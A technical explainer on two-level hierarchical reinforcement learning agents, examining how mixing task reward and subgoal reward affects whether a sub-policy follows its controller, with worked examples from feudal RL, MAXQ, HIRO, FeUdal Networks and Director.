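# Whether sub-policies in hierarchical agents still follow their controller when they also earn the task reward

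## Two-level agents and the two rewards

Hierarchical reinforcement learning methods train software agents to make decisions on more than one timescale. In the common two-level form, a *high-level controller* picks an intermediate target, or *subgoal*, and a *sub-policy* receives the subgoal and chooses the individual actions. Papers also call the controller a manager or meta-controller, and the sub-policy a worker, sub-controller or low-level policy. The sub-policy is itself trained, so its behaviour, including whether it pursues the subgoal, depends on what earned it reward during training.

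*Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2017) includes screenshots of a two-level agent playing an Atari game. The controller selected a patch of the screen as a subgoal, and the sub-policy moved the game character there. When the controller then selected a different patch, the sub-policy instead went to collect a key worth points. During training, the sub-policy had earned reward both for carrying out subgoals and for scoring. The general question is whether a sub-policy still follows its controller when it also earns the task reward.

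### Basic terms

Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the textbook account of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment (in an Atari game, roughly the picture on the screen) and selects an *action*, such as a joystick move. One step later, it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward in the long run, which may mean accepting less at the next step.

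The usual measure of "the long run" is the *discounted return*:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value with γ = 0.99, and for almost nothing with γ = 0.9. A *value function* gives the expected return from a given state if the agent follows a given policy. The action-value function gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. Many learning algorithms estimate one of these functions and shift the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

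Sutton and Barto also warn that designers should reward a chess program for winning, not for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces, because the program might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Designers of two-level agents accept this risk and reward subgoals deliberately, because they face a difficulty that the chess advice does not solve.

### Why researchers added a second level

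The difficulty is sparse reward. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its main example. The player scores nothing until they climb down ladders and cross the room to a key, which gives 100 points. Reaching a door then gives another 300. A deep Q-network, a standard *flat agent* at the time (one with a single policy and no controller above it), scored 0, and the best earlier system the paper cites averaged 4.16. Random joystick moves almost never complete the route, so the agent almost never gets a reward to learn from.

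The effect is easier to follow in a smaller problem from the same paper. Six states lie in a row; the agent starts at the second, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. Ending pays 1 if the agent has visited the sixth state and 0.01 otherwise. A move to the left always works, while a move to the right works half the time and otherwise sends the agent left. Ordinary Q-learning, a flat method, settled on going straight to the first state for 0.01. The two-level version, which could choose any of the six states as a subgoal and rewarded its lower level for getting there, averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to go right reaches the sixth state only one time in five.

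Subgoals help here because they give the lower level something to learn from long before the task gives any reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, lists other benefits. A hierarchy can make it easier to work out which decision led to a distant result, and an agent can reuse skills from one task in another. The overview also describes a drawback, which is that a badly chosen set of skills may rule out the best possible behaviour, whereas a flat policy can always represent it, at least in principle. The case for hierarchy is therefore mostly that it makes learning faster.

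### One cycle of a two-level agent

The Atari agent of Dilokthanakul and colleagues is a simple example of the cycle. In one version, the designers divide the screen into 36 square patches. The controller looks at the screen and picks one of 37 subgoals. Thirty-six of these are to change the pixels in a particular patch, and the last is a null option that carries no reward of its own. The subgoal then stays in place for c = 100 steps.

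At each of those steps, the sub-policy receives the current screen and the subgoal and selects an action. The game returns a new screen and perhaps some points. A fixed formula then computes how much of the change on the screen fell inside the chosen patch, and the sub-policy earns reward in proportion. After 100 steps, the controller receives all the points the game gave during those steps and picks another subgoal.

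The controller is also a reinforcement learner. Its actions are subgoals, and it chooses one every c steps. With c = 100, it makes 20 decisions over 2,000 steps of play, while the sub-policy makes 2,000. The controller learns only from the points, so it comes to prefer subgoals that tended to precede a good score.

Recent systems use the same structure. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) works with simulated robots. Its controller chooses a target position every c steps, and its sub-policy earns more reward the closer it gets to that position. The controller earns the environment's reward plus a bonus for choosing subgoals with predictable outcomes. In Kulkarni and colleagues' agent, a subgoal lasts until the sub-policy reaches it or the episode ends, rather than for a fixed number of steps.

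Sutton and Barto note that a high-level agent's decisions can form part of the *state* that a lower-level agent faces. The sub-policy therefore receives a subgoal as one more input, alongside the pixels, and nothing in the mathematics marks it as a command. If the sub-policy follows the subgoal, it does so because this raised its return in training, so the choice of reward for the lower level is the central design decision.

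### Mixing the two rewards

Two quantities are available to reward the sub-policy. The *task reward* is what the environment gives for the task itself, such as points in a game; papers often call it extrinsic reward. The *goal reward* is what the sub-policy gets for carrying out its current subgoal, and papers often call it intrinsic reward. Dilokthanakul and colleagues combine them with a single weight, β:

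r = β·r_task + (1−β)·r_goal

At β = 0 the sub-policy earns only the goal reward. Kulkarni and colleagues use this setup, which follows an older rule called reward hiding. Under that rule, the sub-policy is rewarded only for doing what its controller asked, whether or not that helps with the task. It therefore has no incentive to do anything but pursue the subgoal, although it may fail to reach it.

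At β = 1 the goal reward disappears, so the sub-policy earns nothing for acting on the subgoal. It still receives the subgoal as an input and could in principle learn to use it as a hint. Dilokthanakul and colleagues found that their agent scored about the same as a flat one at this setting.

When β is between 0 and 1, both rewards influence the sub-policy. Suppose it has time to reach either a coin worth 1 in task reward or a door worth 1 in goal reward, but not both. It earns β for the coin and 1−β for the door, so the door is the better choice when β is below 0.5 and the coin is better when β is above 0.5.

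β alone is a poor guide to each reward's influence, because the two rewards rarely have the same scale. In the Atari agent, the designers cap the task reward at 1 per step, while the patch formula gives at most 0.05 per step. At β = 0.5, picking up one key is therefore worth as much as 20 steps of perfect performance on the subgoal. The same β would give a quite different balance in an agent whose rewards had different scales.

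The notation can also mislead, because several papers use α for the weight but define it in opposite ways. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets et al., 2017) describes a two-level agent whose sub-policy maximises the task reward plus α times the goal reward, so a higher α puts more weight on the subgoal. Dividing the sum by 1+α doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives the task reward a weight of β = 1/(1+α). The team drew α from the range 0 to 1 in their main experiments, so β never fell below 0.5.

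Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2019), in *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, trained teams of players for a simulated ball game. Their α multiplies the *task* reward, so it equals β. An α of 0.9 therefore means β = 0.9 in the ball game but about β = 0.53 in FeUdal Networks. During training, α starts at 1 and drops by a fixed step each time the team's performance in evaluation games passes a threshold, so the players first learn to be useful to the team, and the weight moves towards the goal reward only later.

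| Agent | Reward for the sub-policy, in the paper's symbols | Task-reward share β |
|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues | goal reward only | 0 |
| Vezhnevets and colleagues | task + α·goal | 1/(1+α), from 0.5 to 1 |
| Dilokthanakul and colleagues | β·task + (1−β)·goal | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, in separate runs |
| Yang and colleagues | α·task + (1−α)·goal | α, falling from 1 during training |

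Researchers have mostly picked one point on this scale for each project without examining the choice further. Klissarov and colleagues say that nobody has yet thoroughly studied the trade-offs in combining the two rewards.

### What "under the controller's direction" can mean

"Following" a controller covers several properties, and an agent can have one of them without another, so whether a sub-policy follows its controller may not have a single yes-or-no answer.

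*Responsiveness* is how much the sub-policy's behaviour changes when the subgoal changes. One can measure it by holding the state fixed, swapping the subgoal, and comparing the action probabilities under each subgoal. If the probabilities are identical, the subgoal has no effect in that state.

*Compliance* is how often the sub-policy achieves the subgoal it was given. It depends on skill as well as incentives. In a test run that Kulkarni and colleagues describe, the controller chose the key, and the sub-policy headed for it, hit a skull and lost the game. That sub-policy had never earned any task reward, so it missed the key for lack of skill. Srivastava and Jerath point out that a robot may be able to reach both a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction, but reach the junction far more reliably. The same sub-policy will therefore have higher compliance if the controller chooses junctions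 as subgoals.

A sub-policy can respond to its subgoal without following it, and FeUdal Networks helps show why. The network is designed so that the sub-policy cannot leave the subgoal out of its calculations. A linear map with no constant term turns the subgoal into a short list of numbers, w, which the network multiplies by a second set of numbers to score each action. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that the controller's output always influences the final policy.

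In an invented case with the same arithmetic, the sub-policy stands between a coin and a door. It scores "go to the coin" as 5 times the first entry of w, and "go to the door" as 1 times the second entry. The subgoal "coin" produces w = (1, 0.5), and the subgoal "door" produces w = (1, 2). Under "coin" the scores are 5 and 0.5, which the network's standard formula (a softmax) turns into a 1.1% chance of heading for the door. Under "door" the scores are 5 and 2, and the chance rises to 4.7%. The sub-policy is responsive, since the new subgoal roughly quadruples the probability of the right action, but it still goes for the coin more than 95% of the time.

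A sub-policy can also comply with its controller without being responsive to it. If the controller only ever instructs it to go to the door, a sub-policy that walks to the door whatever its input will always comply.

The goal reward in the ball game shows that designers can aim for responsiveness without aiming for compliance. Yang and colleagues never specify what any skill should look like. They train a second network to predict, from a player's recent movements, which skill the controller had selected, and they reward the player when the prediction is good. This encourages behaviour that differs recognisably from skill to skill, which is close to responsiveness. Compliance hardly applies, because no skill has a target behaviour until the players develop one.

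The last property concerns *conflict*, when the subgoal and the task reward favour different actions. Overall compliance is a weak guide to which reward the sub-policy follows in these cases. A controller trained on the task reward will tend to choose subgoals that lead towards that reward, so conflict may be rare in ordinary play. Suppose it occurs for 5 subgoals in every 100. A sub-policy that pursues the task reward in all 5 of those cases, but reaches every other subgoal, still has a compliance rate of 95%.

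## Hiding the task reward from the lower level

Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, gave the strictest answer to what a sub-policy should earn. They modelled their agent on a fiefdom, in which each manager sets tasks for the level below, rewards or punishes it, and has to satisfy the level above. The agent can have many levels, so they refer to super-managers, managers and sub-managers. In a two-level agent, the manager is the controller and the sub-manager is the sub-policy.

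### The rules of the feudal system

Under *reward hiding*, the rule behind the β = 0 setup, a sub-manager earns the reward for achieving its subgoal even when the subgoal was a mistake, and earns nothing if it misses the subgoal but happens to bring about what its manager was trying to achieve. The manager has to find out which subgoals are worth setting. FeUdal Networks takes its name from this system, but Vezhnevets and colleagues call their mixture of rewards a softer approach.

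*Information hiding* limits what each level can observe. A manager observes the world only at the scale of its own decisions, for example which quarter of a maze the agent is in. It also observes whether its sub-manager succeeded and at what cost, but not how. The sub-manager observes its own subgoal but not the task its manager is working on. Information hiding is mainly meant to reduce the number of situations each level has to learn about. It also affects obedience, because a sub-manager that has no incentive to pursue the higher task under reward hiding now also lacks the knowledge it would need to do so.

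Dayan and Hinton also let a manager learn from a result only if every level below it did as instructed. Suppose a manager orders a move south and the agent ends up in the area to the east. The manager's estimate of how good "south" is should not change, because the sub-manager did not carry out the order. The rule depends on sub-managers usually obeying. If they often disobeyed, the manager would have few results to learn from, and its estimates would apply only to the rare cases in which they obeyed.

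### Competence before success

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* explains that the designers fix the set of commands, and the reward for satisfying each one, before learning begins. The sub-manager doesn't need to understand the commands. Given the command "south", it tries various actions, earns reward when one takes the agent across the southern edge of its area, and gradually learns to choose such actions whenever it receives that command.

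None of this requires the agent to have solved the task. An agent wandering at random in a block two squares wide will cross the edge within a few steps, but may need thousands of steps to find a single goal square in a large maze.

Dayan later returned to the idea with groups of agents in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), which used a simulated game with a speaker and a listener. The listener can move, but only the speaker, which cannot move, can see which of 12 landmarks is the target. The speaker was the manager and earned more reward the closer the listener came to the true target. The listener earned more the closer it came to whichever landmark the speaker had named.

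The listener trained for 10,000 episodes before the speaker began to learn. During that time, the speaker named landmarks more or less at random, and the listener became good at going to them. Once the listener was predictable, the speaker could learn which landmark to name, and it eventually named the right one every time. After 100,000 episodes, the pair's average score was −7.79 (closer to zero is better). The best system in which both agents shared the task reward scored −15.96, and walking to the middle of the landmarks scores −19.56.

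With only three landmarks, the shared-reward system did very slightly better, so the reward-hiding system had an advantage only when there were more instructions to choose from. Reward hiding was also not the only difference between the systems, because Ahilan and Dayan decided in advance which message stood for which landmark, while the shared-reward agents had to develop their own code. The game also couldn't show whether a listener would disobey to reach the true target, since the listener couldn't know where it was.

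### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton tested their system on a maze of 32×32 squares in which the agent had to find a goal at an unknown location. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into four smaller blocks, and so on down to single squares, with a manager for each block. Most managers could order a move to the next block north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal inside the current block. The top manager, responsible for the whole maze, could only order a search. The lowest level could only move one square at a time.

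They compared this system with ordinary flat Q-learning by measuring the average number of steps to the goal from every possible starting square. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves on orders the agent could not carry out, such as moving into a wall, and on searches in the wrong block. Later it learned much faster than the flat agent. Once a high-level manager had settled on the part of the maze containing the goal, it could send the agent straight there without exploring every square on the way. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the feudal system overtook the flat one sooner when the task was more complex.

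When Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal, the pattern was similar. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location but then explored efficiently, because its lower levels could still navigate. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune the learning parameters and that the results need careful interpretation. The curves are better evidence for the slow start and fast finish than for the size of either effect.

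An experiment in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) supports the point about moved goals. Manenti and Iannelli trained a two-level agent to reach a tile in a small grid of rooms, with a sub-policy that earned only goal reward. After they moved the tile to a different room, the trained agent needed about 6,816 episodes to learn the new task, 21% fewer than the 8,620 needed by a two-level agent starting from scratch. This is a modest gain, given that the sub-policy already knew how to move around the grid.

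### Costs that Dayan and Hinton admit

A sub-manager has to learn every subgoal its manager might set, including ones the task never requires. In the maze, the feudal system learned to move efficiently from one quarter to another even where this did not help it reach the goal, and these unused skills let it adapt when the goal moved. Dayan and Hinton accept that learning every subgoal can be very inefficient for some tasks, and they expect the method to be more useful where the task can change.

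Dayan and Hinton also point out that a sub-manager that knew its super-manager's task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager, so hiding the task can hurt performance. They hide it anyway because if every sub-manager knew everything relevant, each would face a problem as large as the original one and the hierarchy would have no purpose. Under their rules, though, a sub-manager that knew the higher task would bypass its manager only if it also earned some reward for that task.

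Dayan and Hinton were more worried about detail that the managers cannot see, which they say can make a problem insoluble for the upper levels. For example, if a barrier runs through the middle of a block, the order "go east" may succeed from one side of the barrier and fail from the other, although the manager sees the same block in both cases.

They also describe an alternative from the same year by Jameson, who built two versions of a two-level controller that balanced an upright pole. In one, the upper level gave commands and the lower level earned more reward the more closely it followed them. In the other, both levels received the same reward from the world. To keep the lower level responsive, this version also required its prediction of future reward to depend significantly on what the upper level sent it. Both versions learned to keep the pole up for long periods, so hiding the task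 reward completely was evidently not necessary for that task.

### When obedience takes the long way round

A sub-policy may do exactly what its controller asked and still serve the task badly. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gave this problem a precise form. In his MAXQ method, a programmer divides a task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends. Dietterich distinguishes two standards for the result:

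- A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the most task reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows.
- A *recursively optimal* policy is one in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

His example is a robot in a room with two doors, which has to reach a goal in the next room. Each step earns a reward of −1. The controller's instruction is "leave the room", and leaving by either door counts as success. Suppose the near door is 3 steps away and leaves 12 steps to the goal, while the far door is 5 steps away and leaves 6.

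| | Near door | Far door |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from the door to the goal | 12 | 6 |
| Whole journey | 15 | 11 |
| Sub-policy's return if both exits pay 0 | −3 | −5 |
| Sub-policy's return if the exits pay −12 and −6 | −15 | −11 |

If both exits give the sub-policy the same reward, it takes the nearer door and the robot walks 15 steps instead of 11. The result is recursively optimal, because each policy performs its own subtask as well as possible, but it is not hierarchically optimal. The sub-policy still follows its controller. It receives the task's step penalties while the robot is in the room and lacks only the part of the task reward that comes after the robot goes through the door.

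Dietterich's remedy is a *pseudo-reward*, an extra reward during training that depends on where the subtask ends. If the pseudo-reward is −12 at the near door and −6 at the far door, the sub-policy's return equals minus the number of steps in the whole journey, and it picks the far door. From this starting square, any gap of more than 2 between the pseudo-rewards would be enough. But a rough guess may fail elsewhere in the room. From a square 2 steps from the near door and 6 from the far one, the full journeys are 14 and 12 steps. If the programmer sets the gap at 3, the sub-policy's return is −5 through the near door and −6 through the far one, so it takes the near door, even though that makes the full journey longer.

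In basic MAXQ, the programmer therefore has to know how good each exit is for the rest of the task. Dietterich acknowledges that this means guessing the optimal policy's value function wherever a subtask can end. In practice he used a simpler scheme, assigning 0 to the intended endings and a fixed penalty such as −100 to all others. This discourages failure but doesn't distinguish between two acceptable exits.

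An algorithm can also work out the exit values. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the whole problem, replaces the guesses with the computed values, and repeats. It eventually reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but may take as long as a flat method. In *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) have the upper level pass down a value for each possible exit. They show that these values often need to cover only the features that both matter to the upper level and can be affected by the lower level. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sub-policy that earns the environment's reward at every step and, when it stops, the upper level's estimate of the final state's value. This is close to the opposite of reward hiding, since the sub-policy pursues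 the upper level's task throughout.

These repairs give up part of the benefit of hiding the task reward. If a sub-policy gets the same reward for leaving by either door, it can learn to leave the room without knowing where the goal is, and the agent can reuse it whenever the goal moves. Once the reward for each door depends on the goal, the sub-policy may need to know the goal's location too. Dietterich preferred to keep subtasks independent of their context because they are much quicker to learn that way, and to relax this only where the resulting loss is serious.

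The controller can also set a more specific subgoal. If "leave by the far door" is a separate subgoal, the sub-policy has only one acceptable ending, and the controller, which does receive the task reward, chooses the door. Dietterich notes that earlier researchers had missed the problem because their subtasks each had a single end state. More specific subgoals also have a drawback, since the controller has more of them to choose from and the sub-policy has more to learn.

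Better learning algorithms alone do not remove the problem. Dietterich criticised the feudal algorithm because it did not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that Carvalho, Melo and Santos have since proved that Q-learning converges at every level of a feudal hierarchy. Manenti and Iannelli proved convergence for their own version, under conditions that include faster learning at the lower level. Their agent settles where each level maximises its own reward, given what the other level does. At that point, a sub-policy that earns reward for leaving by any door can still be using a door its controller did not choose.

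### What can go wrong when the sub-policy obeys

A sub-policy can satisfy the definition of a subgoal while defeating its purpose. In Dietterich's example from the same two rooms, the robot can also move west, and the programmer counts the second room's subtask as successful when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the sub-policy sends the robot back to the first room. The first room's sub-policy then sends it out again, and the loop never ends, although every subtask keeps succeeding. Counting only the goal as success fixes this case. In a larger maze of hallways and intersections, Dietterich had to specify that a robot leaving a hallway must reach a different intersection, because otherwise the easiest way to comply was to step back into the intersection it had just left.

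A sub-policy also cannot learn from subgoals it cannot reach, because it gets the same reward whatever it does. Timing can make an otherwise reasonable subgoal unreachable. Ahilan and Dayan found that an untrained speaker changed its instructions so often that the listener had little chance to make progress on one before the next arrived. They made the speaker repeat each message for 8 steps in episodes of 25 steps. Without repetition, the feudal pair did only about as well as the best system with a shared reward.

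Finally, reward hiding requires the sub-policy to carry out even wrong orders, so a sub-policy sent into a dead end earns its full reward for getting there. The mistake is corrected only when the controller loses task reward and learns to give a different order. Designers can make exceptions by applying particular penalties directly to the sub-policy. In another of Ahilan and Dayan's games, three listeners had to cover three targets without colliding, and they received the collision penalty directly. They learned to avoid collisions while following instructions that did not mention them, and they collided less than a quarter as often as agents trained on a shared reward. Ahilan and Dayan acknowledge that the direct penalty made their reward hiding incomplete.

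### HIRO, a later system trained on goal reward alone

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the strict division of rewards to simulated robots. Their agent, HIRO, controls a four-legged "ant". The controller collects the task reward and, at regular intervals, specifies how the positions of the ant's body and limbs should change. The sub-policy's reward at each step is minus the distance between the position it reached and the one the controller asked for:

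r_goal = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖

Here s_t is the current position, g_t is the change in position the controller sets as the subgoal, and s_{t+1} is the position one step later. This is the β = 0 case. The reward rises as the ant gets closer, so the sub-policy can learn even from a subgoal the ant never quite reaches.

Ant Push, one of the tasks, shows why it can help for a sub-policy to obey its controller. A movable block stands between the ant and its target, and the environment rewards the ant for approaching the target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into a position that closes off the route. It has to go left around the block first and then push it aside. A sub-policy that also earned the task reward would have some incentive to walk straight ahead, while HIRO's sub-policy has that incentive only if the controller sends it that way.

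After 10 million steps of training, HIRO succeeded in 92% of attempts at Ant Push, 99% in a maze, and 66% at Ant Fall, where the ant has to push a block into a chasm and cross over it. An agent with no hierarchy made almost no progress on any of the tasks. Nachum and colleagues also tried a hierarchical method whose sub-policies relied only on the task reward, but could not get reasonable results from it, possibly because that reward gives little help in learning to walk. These experiments compared goal reward alone with task reward alone, so they don't show how a mixture would have done.

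Dayan and Hinton's feudal managers ignored any result that followed from disobedience, whereas HIRO's controller keeps its old records but changes the subgoals in them. It does this because the sub-policy keeps improving, so a subgoal from early in training would now produce different behaviour. For each old record, HIRO considers ten possible subgoals, including the original one and the change in position that occurred. It picks the one most likely to make the *current* sub-policy act as the old one did. The controller can then learn from the record as if it had given that subgoal. Without this correction, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall.

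Nachum and colleagues also found that learning unnecessary subgoals can hurt performance. In one variant, they trained the sub-policy on random subgoals as well as the controller's. It learned faster at first but soon stopped improving, perhaps, they suggest, because it had to learn to reach almost any subgoal. In another, they trained the sub-policy on random subgoals for 2 million steps and then froze it while the controller learned. This variant did worse than HIRO on the harder navigation tasks, where different stages of the route require different skills, but better on a simpler task in which the ant collects apples and avoids bombs.

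## What the lower level gains from seeing the task reward

HIRO's sub-policy solved difficult tasks on goal reward alone. The practical reason to add the task reward is that subgoals are coarse. A controller that picks a new subgoal every 8 or 100 steps cannot react to what happens in between, and it can only specify what its subgoals can express.

Suppose the controller in a maze game picks the right-hand side of the screen as the subgoal. Two routes take equally long, and one of them passes a row of coins. A sub-policy rewarded only for reaching the subgoal has no reason to prefer that route. The controller could choose more detailed or more frequent subgoals, but it would then be doing the lower level's work. With even a small weight on the task reward, the sub-policy learns to collect the coins on its way to the subgoal. The two rewards do not conflict here, because the task reward only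 affects which of two equally fast routes the sub-policy takes.

A similar argument applies to planning, in which an agent compares sequences of skills before it acts. Klissarov and colleagues, citing work by Sutton and others, report that skills that take the environment's reward into account are much more effective for planning than skills that don't.

### Directions as subgoals in FeUdal Networks

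In FeUdal Networks, the sub-policy earns both the task reward and a reward for following its controller. The system learns to convert the screen into a list of numbers, the *latent state* s_t. The controller's subgoal, g_t, is a direction in the space of latent states, so it specifies how the state should change over the next c = 10 steps. Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions to destinations because a sub-policy can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction, such as "swim up for air" in a submarine game, can also be useful in many places.

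The goal reward measures how well the agent's recent movement matches the recent subgoals:

r_goal(t) = (1/c) · Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1 to c

For each of the last c subgoals, the formula takes the cosine of the angle between the requested direction and the change in the state since the controller set that subgoal. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if the subgoal is (1, 0), a change of (3, 0) scores 1 and a change of (3, 3) scores 0.71. A change of (0.3, 0) also scores 1, because the cosine does not depend on distance. The goal reward therefore does not determine how far the agent goes or many of the details of how it gets there.

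The sub-policy maximises R + αR_I, the return from the task reward plus α times the return from the goal reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues introduce this softer version of reward hiding without arguing for it, and rely on their experiments to show that it helps. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the reward in the environments tested may have carried a lot of useful information.

The task reward had less influence than one might expect from β, which never fell below 0.5. The team limited the game's reward to between −1 and 1 per step, the same range as the goal reward. At α = 0.5, picking up an object worth 1 earns as much as two steps of perfect movement in the requested direction. But many games give points only occasionally, while the goal reward arrives at every step, so it can dominate long stretches of play.

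Montezuma's Revenge is the extreme case, because the sub-policy has only the goal reward to learn from until it reaches the key. FeUdal Networks solved the first room in under 200 million observations and later scored up to 2,600 points. The flat agent needed more than 300 million to solve the same room.

The two levels can also discount future rewards at different rates. In the tests across a range of Atari games, the sub-policy's discount rate was 0.95, while the controller's was 0.95 or 0.99. A reward 50 steps away counts for about 8% of its full value at 0.95 and about 61% at 0.99. When the controller's rate is 0.99, the task reward trains the sub-policy to pursue points it can earn soon, and only the subgoals can direct it toward more distant ones.

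### What happened without one of the rewards

Vezhnevets and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time and compared the scores. In one version, the sub-policy earned only the goal reward (β = 0). This version scored higher than the other altered versions but lower than the full system, and the team concluded that letting the sub-policy receive the external reward helps.

The other altered versions included one with destinations instead of directions and one whose controller learned by a more standard method. Another had no goal reward, and it also did clearly worse than the full system. That result is harder to interpret because the team also changed the controller's training, and either change could have lowered the score. The controller received its learning signal through the sub-policy instead of learning which directions lead to a good score, so its output no longer had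 any fixed meaning as a subgoal.

The best mixture also depended on the game. The team fixed the other training settings, varied α between 0 and 1, and recorded scores after 200 million observations. Agents with a higher α clearly tended to score better in Gravitar and Amidar, but the best α could be lower in other games. In Gravitar and Amidar, scores were best near β = 0.5, the lowest share of task reward in the range, so an even smaller share might have worked better.

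Gravitar and Amidar are also among the games in which FeUdal Networks beat the flat agents by a wide margin, and playing them well requires planning ahead. A flat agent with a short planning horizon did best in Seaquest and Breakout, and a flat agent also won in Alien. Following the controller may help most where distant rewards matter, since the controller is the part of the agent trained to pursue them, but two games are not much evidence for a general rule.

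### Director with and without the task reward

Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the same choice on many more tasks in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*. Their agent, Director, learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how the situation will change after each action. Both levels train on sequences that the world model generates. Every 8 steps, the controller picks a subgoal, a state of the world model for the sub-policy to try to reach. Each state consists of 1,024 numbers, too many for the controller to choose one by one, so another network compresses it into eight symbols with eight possible values each. The controller chooses the symbols, and the network expands them into a full state.

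In the standard version of Director, the sub-policy earns only the goal reward, which is highest when the current state matches the subgoal in both direction and size. In the second version, it learns from the goal return, weighted 1.0, and the task return, weighted 0.5, which gives β = 1/3. Director rescales each kind of return by its recent variation before combining them, so β is a better guide to the balance here than in FeUdal Networks. The second version was meant to let the sub-policy fill in details that the controller might be too coarse to provide.

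For comparison, the team used DreamerV2, a flat agent with the same kind of world model. The paper presents the results as learning curves rather than final scores, and describes them as follows:

| Tasks | Goal reward only | Goal and task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 varied tasks: Atari games, robot control, 3D mazes and the survival game Crafter | learns successfully across all four domains | matches DreamerV2 |
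| 20 robot-control tasks | solves a wide range | matches DreamerV2 and exceeds it on some tasks |
| 55 Atari games | solves a wide range | matches DreamerV2, with a higher median score relative to human players |
| 4 mazes for an ant robot and 4 puzzles about stepping on pads in the right order, all with very sparse reward | solves all eight | not reported |

Hafner and colleagues concluded that the task reward was "not as important as expected" for the sub-policy, although adding it closed the gap to DreamerV2. In a Google Research post, Hafner (2022) attributes the improvement to more precise movements.

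In *On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization*, Cristea-Platon, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) point out that DreamerV2 outperformed standard Director on many single tasks. They suggest that hierarchy helps most when a task combines several skills. In a maze, the robot has to learn to walk and then use walking to navigate, whereas in a running task it only has to learn to run.

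The standard version may have done so well partly because a subgoal can itself convey the task. In the Atari game Pong, Director's controller set a subgoal showing a higher score, and the sub-policy reached it by outplaying its opponent. In a 3D maze, the subgoal showed the animation that plays when the agent collects the reward object. The sub-policy earned no task reward in either case, but it could reach its subgoal only by doing the task. This works less well when success depends on details that the subgoal cannot specify. Hafner and colleagues list two such limitations. The controller changes subgoals on a fixed schedule, which may hurt tasks that need precise timing, and it has to specify a complete state even when only part of it matters.

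On the sparse tasks, standard Director reached the goal in all four ant mazes, while DreamerV2 succeeded only in the smallest. But Director's controller also earned a bonus for exploring new states, which the team found was necessary for success in the ant maze. The experiment therefore supports combining exploration with subgoals. It does not show whether a sub-policy that also earned the task reward would have done as well.

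Cristea-Platon and colleagues found that the standard version may have an advantage when conditions change. They trained Director and a newer flat agent, DreamerV3, to steer a four-legged robot to a ball in a small box. The reward rose as the robot approached the ball, and both agents received it as an input. They learned about equally well. The researchers then replaced the reward with a constant penalty until the robot touched the ball, which gave no clue to the ball's location. Director still reached an average of 29.5 balls per episode, against 12 for the flat agent. In an S-shaped maze that neither had seen, Director succeeded in 60% of attempts and the flat agent in none. The researchers suggest that the flat agent had learned to rely less on what it could see. They compared a whole hierarchy with a flat agent, so they could not isolate the effect of the sub-policy's reward.

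### Whether the controller still contributes

Hafner and colleagues trained the sub-policy in the standard version of their agent on goal reward alone, to show that the two levels could work together. They criticise earlier attempts, citing FeUdal Networks, for needing to give the sub-policy the task reward, which they describe as "calling into question the benefit of their high-level controller." A sub-policy that earns the task reward can in principle learn the whole task alone, so a good score does not show that the subgoals helped. They also say that FeUdal Networks showed no clear benefit over a flat agent.

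The FeUdal experiments are evidence against part of this criticism. When the sub-policy earned only the goal reward, only the subgoals gave it an incentive to do anything useful for the task. This version still outscored the other altered versions, so the controller must have been choosing useful subgoals. The full system also clearly beat the flat agents in several games, including by a factor of 7 in Frostbite, so "no clear benefit" seems too harsh as a general conclusion.

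However, a controller that helps a sub-policy with no other guidance may add little once the sub-policy can pursue points directly. The test of different values of α is better evidence on that question, and a strong goal reward was clearly better in only two games.

The criticism also applies to Director's second version. With the task reward, its scores rose to about the level of the flat agent, as one would expect if the sub-policy had started to ignore its subgoals and learned the task as a flat agent does. The higher median on Atari suggests that the hierarchy still helped in some games. But the score rises whether the sub-policy carries out its subgoals more skilfully or abandons them whenever points are nearby. Neither team measured how often the sub-policy achieved its subgoal when the task reward favoured something else.

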